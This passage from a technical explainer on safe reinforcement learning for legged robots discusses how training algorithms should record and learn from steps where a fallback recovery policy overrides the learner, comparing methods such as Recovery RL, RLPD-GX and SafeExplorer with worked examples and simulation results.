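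The jump skips the dangerous settings between the two gaits, but the robot must still stay in physical states from which a known gait can recover. If the 60 cm gait is stable but needs a tilt of 12 degrees, the switch will fire in every trial and GoSafe will never learn that the gait works. A backup policy that can recover from 15 degrees would prevent these switches.

*GoSafe* demonstrated the method on a Furuta pendulum, a pendulum on the end of a rotating arm. In 2023, Sukhija and colleagues followed it with GoSafeOpt, which aims to make this global search more scalable. According to As and colleagues, these methods are remarkably sample-efficient on real machines but work only for policies with few parameters. A simple controller with three parameters and ten possible values for each has 1,000 combinations to search. With ten parameters there are ten billion, and a neural network has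 thousands of parameters or more.

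## Learning from data that two policies produced

The switching rule and the exploration method determine which experience the learner collects. A training algorithm can still waste that experience or learn incorrectly from it, because most algorithms assume that a single policy chose all the actions.

For example, a robot is learning to walk faster. Its action is a forward push between −1 and 1, and the fallback policy takes over whenever the body tilts more than 15 degrees. Here are four steps from an invented training log.

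| Step | Tilt | Learner proposes | Robot executes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5° | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 2 | 12° | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 3 | 17° | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 9° | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

In step 3 the fallback policy brakes, and the robot straightens up. The difficulty is what the training algorithm should do with that step.

### How a handover misleads the learner

Many algorithms for continuous actions train two networks together. The **actor** is the learner's policy, and the **critic** estimates how much reward will follow an action. To improve the actor, the algorithm calculates the **gradient**, the direction in which a small change to the action would raise the critic's estimate, and adjusts the actor to shift its actions in that direction.

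In step 3 the gradient is zero because, as Cao and colleagues point out, the executed action no longer depends on the learner once a hard switch fires. The robot would have braked with −0.5 whether the learner had proposed 0.8 or 0.1, so the step doesn't show how the proposal should change. AutoSafe blends the two policies' actions partly to preserve some of the gradient.

The critic has a similar problem if it learns the value of proposals. Every proposal at 17 degrees leads to the same braking and the same next state, so the critic learns the same value for all of them. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this **action aliasing** in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. The equal values are accurate while the fallback policy is on, but the learner can't use them to tell a sensible proposal from a reckless one.

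On-policy algorithms can also credit the learner with an action it did not choose. They make an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic expected, and less likely if it turned out worse. Suppose the log contains the executed action, and the outcome after step 3 is better than the critic expected. The algorithm then treats −0.5 as the learner's own choice and makes the learner more likely to brake at 17 degrees. The learner's actual choice had no influence on the outcome, so step 3 should contribute zero to the policy update on average.

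### Which action to store

The main remedies differ in what they record for step 3 and how they use it.

| Remedy | Record of step 3 | What the learner gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Store the executed action | −0.5 | The effect of braking at 17°, but nothing about pushing with 0.8 |
| Store the proposed action (filter as part of the environment) | 0.8 | Proposing 0.8 at 17° leads to a tilt of 9° |
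| Treat the filter as part of the policy | 0.8 and −0.5 | The value of braking, and how the filter's output depends on the proposal |
| Reweight by importance sampling | −0.5 and a weight | Braking counts according to how likely the learner was to choose it |
| Mask the step | No action for the policy update | Nothing directly, but steps 1 and 2 still get credit or blame for what followed |

Storing the executed action keeps the training data consistent with the robot's physics. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this in *GUARDIAN* with a method called RLPD-GX. A filter replaces each unsafe proposal with the nearest permitted action, and only the replacement is logged. The training log therefore contains no data on rejected actions, so the critic's estimates of their value are guesses. To keep errors in these estimates from spreading, RLPD-GX calculates the value of each next state from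 permitted actions alone. Cai and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this calculation converges.

The actor's update in RLPD-GX still uses the critic's estimate for any action the learner proposes, whether or not it is permitted. If the critic overestimates the value of a push of 0.8, the learner can keep proposing it indefinitely, because the filter replaces it each time, so no data arrive to correct the estimate.

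Recovery RL stores the proposed action because Thananjeyan and colleagues worried that a learner trained on executed actions would never connect its own proposals with their results, and so would keep proposing the same unsafe actions. With the proposed action in the log, the learner trains in a filtered environment, as in the perfect-filter theorem. In that environment, proposing to push forward at 17 degrees straightens the robot.

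The record is accurate only while the same fallback policy remains in use. If the fallback policy improves during training, as in Recovery RL, old entries show what happened under an earlier version of it. If someone switches it off, pushing with 0.8 at 17 degrees may cause a fall.

An engineer who logs both the proposed and the executed action can train different components on each. Recovery RL trains the learner on the proposed actions and the risk estimate on the actions the two policies executed together, because the risk estimate has to describe how the robot actually behaves.

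### The filter in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues compare two of these options for filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Suppose pushes above 0.5 are unsafe in some state and the best push is 0.3. The filter replaces proposed pushes of both 0.6 and 0.9 with 0.5.

If the filter is part of the environment, the critic learns the value of proposals. All proposals above 0.5 have the same value, so a perfect critic is flat there, and its gradient does not move a learner that proposes 0.9 towards 0.3.

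If the filter is part of the policy, the critic learns only the value of executed actions. It can then tell that a push slightly below 0.5 would be better. But the algorithm has to pass this information back through the filter, by multiplying the slope of the value by the slope of the filter $\phi$. If the value falls by 2 for each extra unit of push, the result for a proposal of 0.9 is

$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial a^L} = \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial a^L} = -2 \times 0 = 0$$

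because a small change in the proposal does not change the filter's output. With several action variables, only the part of the gradient that points straight across the safety limit disappears. Where two limits meet in a corner, more of it disappears.

In theory, both versions lose the same information, and Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same in both. In practice, a critic that learns from data is never perfectly flat, and its errors may leave a gradient for the learner to follow. The version with the filter in the policy lacks this gradient because the filter's own gradient is exactly zero.

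Both versions produce identical updates at every step if the policy is stochastic and the critic estimates the value of states instead of actions, as in advantage actor-critic (A2C).

The experiments covered a pendulum, a quadrotor, a building's energy system and a navigation task, with seven training runs per method. With TD3, an algorithm with a deterministic policy, treating the filter as part of the environment worked clearly better than treating it as part of the policy on every task except the pendulum, where the results were nearly equal. Several runs with the filter in the policy never converged.

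The usual remedy is a penalty for corrections, like the one that helped the simulated quadrotor. Here it grows with the square of the correction:

$$\hat{r} = r - w\,\|a^L - a\|^2$$

With $w = 1$, the penalty is 0.16 for proposing 0.9 and 0.01 for proposing 0.6, so it favours proposals closer to the safe range. When the filter is part of the policy, a reward penalty cannot fix the zero slope. One alternative is to add the squared distance directly to the actor's loss. The effect of this term weakens as the proposal approaches 0.5, so it moves proposals to the limit but not beyond it. It also doesn't account for later steps. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts all future penalties, which can move proposals further inside the safe range.

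The second critic and the direct penalty both improved TD3 with the filter in the policy on all four tasks. The second critic did better on three tasks, and the direct penalty did better on navigation, where the shortest path runs close to the obstacles and the best action tends to lie on the limit anyway. On every task, at least one of the two matched or beat TD3 with the filter in the environment and a reward penalty.

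The improvement required passing gradients through the filter, which took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The figures come from the best of four penalty weights for each method, so an engineer who can try only one or two may do worse. On the pendulum, a large penalty in the reward badly reduced performance.

### Leaving the fallback policy's steps out

SafeExplorer removes the fallback policy's steps from the policy update. Daneshmand and colleagues derive the correct update from the probability of a whole episode $\tau$. Let $\theta$ be the learner's parameters, $\mathcal{L}$ the steps on which the learner acted and $\mathcal{F}$ the steps on which the fallback policy acted. Then

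$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{t \in \mathcal{L}} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\prod_{t \in \mathcal{F}} \pi_F(a_t \mid s_t)\prod_{t} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Only the product over the learner's steps contains $\theta$. Taking the logarithm turns the products into sums, and every term without $\theta$ has a derivative of zero. The gradient of the total reward that the two policies earn together is therefore

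$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{both}} = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\sum_{t \in \mathcal{L}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the episode's total reward. The fallback policy's probabilities have dropped out, so nobody needs to know them. The fallback policy can be a planner, a hand-written routine or anything else that does not change with $\theta$.

In the walking example, the sum has terms for steps 1, 2 and 4, but step 3 still affects the update through the reward. The push of 0.9 in step 2 tipped the robot past 15 degrees, so the robot lost the next step's reward, and the algorithm counts that loss against the push. Apart from the mask, SafeExplorer updates its policy as proximal policy optimization (PPO) does, averaging over the learner's steps.

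The 2026 theorem requires a switching rule that depends only on the state. Recovery RL's rule also depends on the proposed action, so a change in the learner changes how often the switch fires. Masking would then discard the proposals that triggered the switch. Under such a rule, storing the proposed action is better for an on-policy learner, because the learner can then discover which proposals cause a handover.

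Daneshmand and colleagues also say that storing the proposed action biases an on-policy update. This seems too strong for a switch that depends only on the state. The proposal in step 3 has no effect on anything that follows, so it makes the gradient noisier but doesn't change its average. The bias comes from storing the executed action and treating it as the learner's.

### Why importance sampling fails

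Off-policy algorithms usually weight each recorded action by importance sampling:

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_F(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Suppose there are only a few possible actions. If the learner brakes at 17 degrees with probability 0.1 and the fallback policy does so with probability 0.5, braking gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. With continuous actions, both probabilities become densities. A fallback policy that always pushes with exactly −0.5 has no density, so the weight is undefined, and capping extreme weights, a common safeguard, doesn't fix this.

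Behind this lies the same lack of overlap that limits COPTIMIST, since at 17 degrees the log only ever contains −0.5.

If the fallback policy is random, the weights exist, but reweighting still usually gives the wrong result when the two policies will keep working together. The reweighted steps add a term to the gradient that generally does not average to zero, even though the learner's choices had no effect on those steps. The weights also vary widely, because a fallback policy is meant to do things that the learner would not. Daneshmand and colleagues measured a variance up to 13 orders of magnitude larger than with masking. A version with capped weights lost 40% of the reward on one of their three robots.

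### A value for the moment of handover

The mask corrects the policy update but not the critic. A critic normally learns the value of a state from its own estimate for the next state. During a long recovery, each estimate depends on the one after it, so errors can build up. When they do, the critic's estimates are poor near the edge of the safe region, where it matters most to estimate accurately how much a handover lowers the return.

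SafeExplorer replaces these estimates with a formula. If the fallback policy returns the robot to the safe region after $k$ steps, or the robot falls on step $k$, the value at the moment of handover is

$$V(s_t) = \begin{cases} \gamma^{k}\,V(s_{t+k}) & \text{if the recovery succeeds} \\ \gamma^{k-1}\,r_{\text{end}} & \text{if the robot falls} \end{cases}$$

where $r_{\text{end}}$ is the reward on the final step. The formula is this short because SafeExplorer sets the reward during recovery to zero for training, although the published scores use the ordinary reward.

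Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the state where the learner resumes control has a value of 50. The handover is then worth about 47.5 if recovery takes 5 steps and about 10 if it takes 159. The learner therefore has a much stronger incentive to avoid states that require a long recovery than those that require a brief correction.

The formula is exact if the robot and the fallback policy are both deterministic and the critic's value for the state where the learner resumes is correct. If either the robot or the fallback policy is random, the formula gives an estimate from a single sample.

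### Copying only the recoveries that worked

The drawback of masking is that the learner gets no training in the states where the fallback policy acts. It can learn to avoid tilting past 15 degrees, but not what to do at 17 degrees. It therefore cannot replace a fallback policy that sometimes fails in those states.

SafeExplorer therefore also trains the learner to imitate the fallback policy in those states, using the extra loss

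$$L_{\text{imitate}} = -\frac{\lambda}{N_F}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{F}} \sigma_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t^F \mid s_t)$$

Here $N_F$ is the number of steps on which the fallback policy acted, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the imitation. The gate $\sigma_t$ is 1 if the recovery containing step $t$ brought the robot back to the safe region, and 0 if it ended in a fall. In the example, the recovery worked, so the learner becomes slightly more likely to push with −0.5 at 17 degrees. If the robot had fallen in step 4, the learner would not have imitated the attempt.

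This deliberately gives up some of the mask's accuracy. The imitation loss is not derived from the reward, so a large $\lambda$ would pull the learner towards a policy that is good at standing still. Daneshmand and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001.

The last part of SafeExplorer is a schedule for the switching rule. The learner starts with a very small safe region, which grows steadily over training.

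### Results on three simulated robots

Daneshmand and colleagues trained each method ten times on HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner that moves in a plane), Ant (a four-legged robot) and a model of the Unitree Go1. Training took 8 million steps on the first two and 16 million on the Go1. The table shows the average number of falls during training, with the final reward on Ant.

| Method | Falls, HalfCheetah | Falls, Ant | Falls, Go1 | Reward, Ant |
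|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no fallback policy | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 | 259 |
| Recovery RL, adapted | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 | 76 |
| Legged-robot method of 2022, adapted | 1,135 | 55,202 | 5,410 | 70 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 17 | 838 | 37,364 | 1,153 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 | 1,530 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 | 2,698 |

PPO fell 255, 43 and 21 times as often as SafeExplorer on the three robots, and SafeExplorer's reward was similar or higher. PPO has no protection, so any safe method would look good in this comparison. The two methods that train against a safety budget, constrained policy optimization and PPO-Lagrangian, fell about as rarely as SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah without any fallback policy, but got less reward. On Ant, constrained policy optimization had about as many falls as SafeExplorer but less than half its reward. Both methods exceeded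 their safety budgets on Ant and the Go1.

The two adapted methods keep little of the published ones except how they record a handover. Both use PPO with SafeExplorer's switching rule and fallback policy. The published Recovery RL stores proposed actions for off-policy learning and has its own switching rule, which the adapted version omits. The comparison therefore tests ways of recording data, not the complete methods. Tuning helped the adapted versions in places, but no tuned version beat SafeExplorer on both falls and reward.

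All of these results depend on a working fallback policy, which Daneshmand and colleagues trained separately in simulation. That training caused 168 falls on HalfCheetah, 17,723 on Ant and 5,469 on the Go1. If these falls are counted against a single training run, the reductions relative to PPO shrink to factors of 21.3, 2.0 and 2.8. The total on Ant is then about 18,600 falls, 22 times as many as with constrained policy optimization. An engineer who already has a recovery controller, or can train one where falls are harmless, can disregard these falls, and one who reuses the same controller for many runs can divide them among those runs.

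No one has yet tested SafeExplorer on a real robot. The simulated runs correspond to about 111 hours of movement each on HalfCheetah and Ant and about 44 hours on the Go1, whereas the A1's efficient gait took 45 minutes of data. The paper presents the method as a correct gradient for PPO, which could also refine a policy trained in simulation, and does not claim that it is practical on hardware.

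### What each part contributes

SafeExplorer's ablations start from an uncorrected update, which treats the fallback policy's actions as the learner's own, and add the method's parts one at a time. The uncorrected update had 11 times as many falls as the full method on HalfCheetah, 5.2 times as many on Ant and 3.4 times as many on the Go1. Its reward was competitive or higher on HalfCheetah and the Go1, so the bias in this update did not always prevent learning. The bias may have helped, because the update makes the fallback policy's actions more likely when outcomes are good, which unintentionally trains the learner to imitate that policy.

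Masking alone gave the lowest reward of any version on HalfCheetah, 1,982. Adding the formula for the value at handover raised this to 3,870 over five runs, but the same version averaged 2,608 over ten, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Gated imitation then raised reward by 1,036 on the Go1 and 2,524 on Ant, but lowered it slightly on HalfCheetah.

This last step adds the imitation and its gate together, so the gains don't show how much the gate matters. The best evidence for the gate is that a softer version, which weighted recoveries by their estimated benefit instead of their outcome, was unstable on HalfCheetah and the Go1. Daneshmand and colleagues attribute the instability to copying failed recoveries.

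### When the fallback policy often fails

The fallback policy was weakest on Ant. Its training penalised strong actions, which a four-legged robot needs when tipping over in three dimensions. To measure how often the policy failed, Daneshmand and colleagues took one SafeExplorer run, collected every state in which the learner had left the safe region, and replayed the fallback policy from each one. On Ant, 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall, compared with 0.2% on HalfCheetah and about 3% on the Go1.

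An unreliable fallback policy can trap a learner in a cycle. The learner leaves the safe region, the recovery fails, the episode ends, and because of the mask, the learner gets no training in how to recover. SafeExplorer reached a reward of 2,250 on Ant in all ten runs. The uncorrected update reached it in two, and the other methods and partial versions never did.

The replay test suggests how imitation broke the cycle. A run without imitation left the safe region 35,150 times, and about 10,400 of its recoveries (29.6%) failed. The full method, with the same fallback policy, left it 16,366 times, and about 1,400 recoveries failed. With imitation, the learner left the region less often, and when it did leave, the weak fallback policy could more often bring it back. The comparison uses one run of each version, so the exact figures could differ in another run.

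Imitation does not make every fallback policy useful. When Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, trained with poor recovery controllers, it fell about three times as often as under PPO and failed to learn the task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend quickly testing a candidate fallback policy before training by starting it in states from which the robot would otherwise fall and counting how often the robot recovers. In their Walker2D study, this count predicted what happened in training, but the fallback policy's own training score did not.

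### Testing with the fallback policy on and off

As the filtered quadrotor example shows, a trained agent should be tested both with the fallback policy on and with it off. The test without the fallback should be run in simulation, or on a robot in a harness that prevents falls.

The gap between the scores comes entirely from episodes in which the learner leaves the safe region, since the two systems are identical until then. Daneshmand and colleagues turn this into a bound. If $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step and $\beta$ the discounted share of time that the learner spends outside the region when it acts alone,

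$$\left|J_{\text{on}} - J_{\text{off}}\right| \le \frac{2\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\beta$$

With a discount of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the right-hand side of the bound is $20{,}000\,\beta$. Two discounted scores can differ by at most 200 under these conditions, so the bound is informative only if $\beta$ is below 1%. The training log does not contain $\beta$ either, because the fallback policy was on throughout, so an engineer has to run the test to measure it.

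A low fallback rate does not show that the learned policy performs well without the fallback policy. Suppose a robot leaves the safe region about once in every 1,000 steps and the fallback policy needs 5 steps to bring it back. The fallback rate is only 0.5%. If the robot falls each time it leaves the safe region without the fallback policy, it completes an average of about 632 steps of a 1,000-step episode and loses about 37% of its reward.

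If the score drops when the fallback policy is off, recordings of the test usually show why. If the robot falls soon after leaving the safe region, the learner has not learned to recover. If the robot stays upright but collects less reward, the fallback policy was doing part of the task, for example by steering towards the goal. A higher score without more failures suggests that the switching rule interrupts behaviour that was going well.

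On Ant, SafeExplorer's learner scored 3,124 without the fallback policy and fell 90 times. In the same test, PPO's learner scored 299 and fell 939 times. With the fallback policy on, SafeExplorer scored 2,698, but that figure averages the last tenth of training, while the test used the finished policy. The difference therefore does not prove that the fallback policy lowered the learner's score. A fair comparison would run the finished policy with and without the fallback policy from the same starting states. On the Go1, the learner scored less alone than with the fallback policy, which was still acting on about 5% of steps at the end of training.

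Testing without the fallback policy can also change which part of a method seems to work. On HalfCheetah, the formula for the value at handover appeared to give the largest gain during training, but in the test without the fallback policy its effect was no larger than the variation between runs.

Besides the two scores, a report on a trained agent should give the fallback rate over time, the number of failures during training and the reward, all at the same number of environment steps for every method. This total includes steps taken under the fallback policy and, unless that policy already existed, the steps used to train it. Training SafeExplorer's fallback policies took another 5 million steps on HalfCheetah, 3 million on Ant and 10 million on the Go1, which the other methods could have used for learning.

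Failure counts should be reported with a level of reward, because a robot that stands still never falls. Daneshmand and colleagues count the falls before a learner first reaches a given reward and stays there, and state how many runs never reach it. The choice of reward can change how methods rank. On HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian typically fell once before reaching 2,400 and succeeded in all ten runs, whereas SafeExplorer fell eight times and succeeded in nine. At rewards of 2,850 and above, no method both succeeded in more runs and fell fewer times than SafeExplorer.
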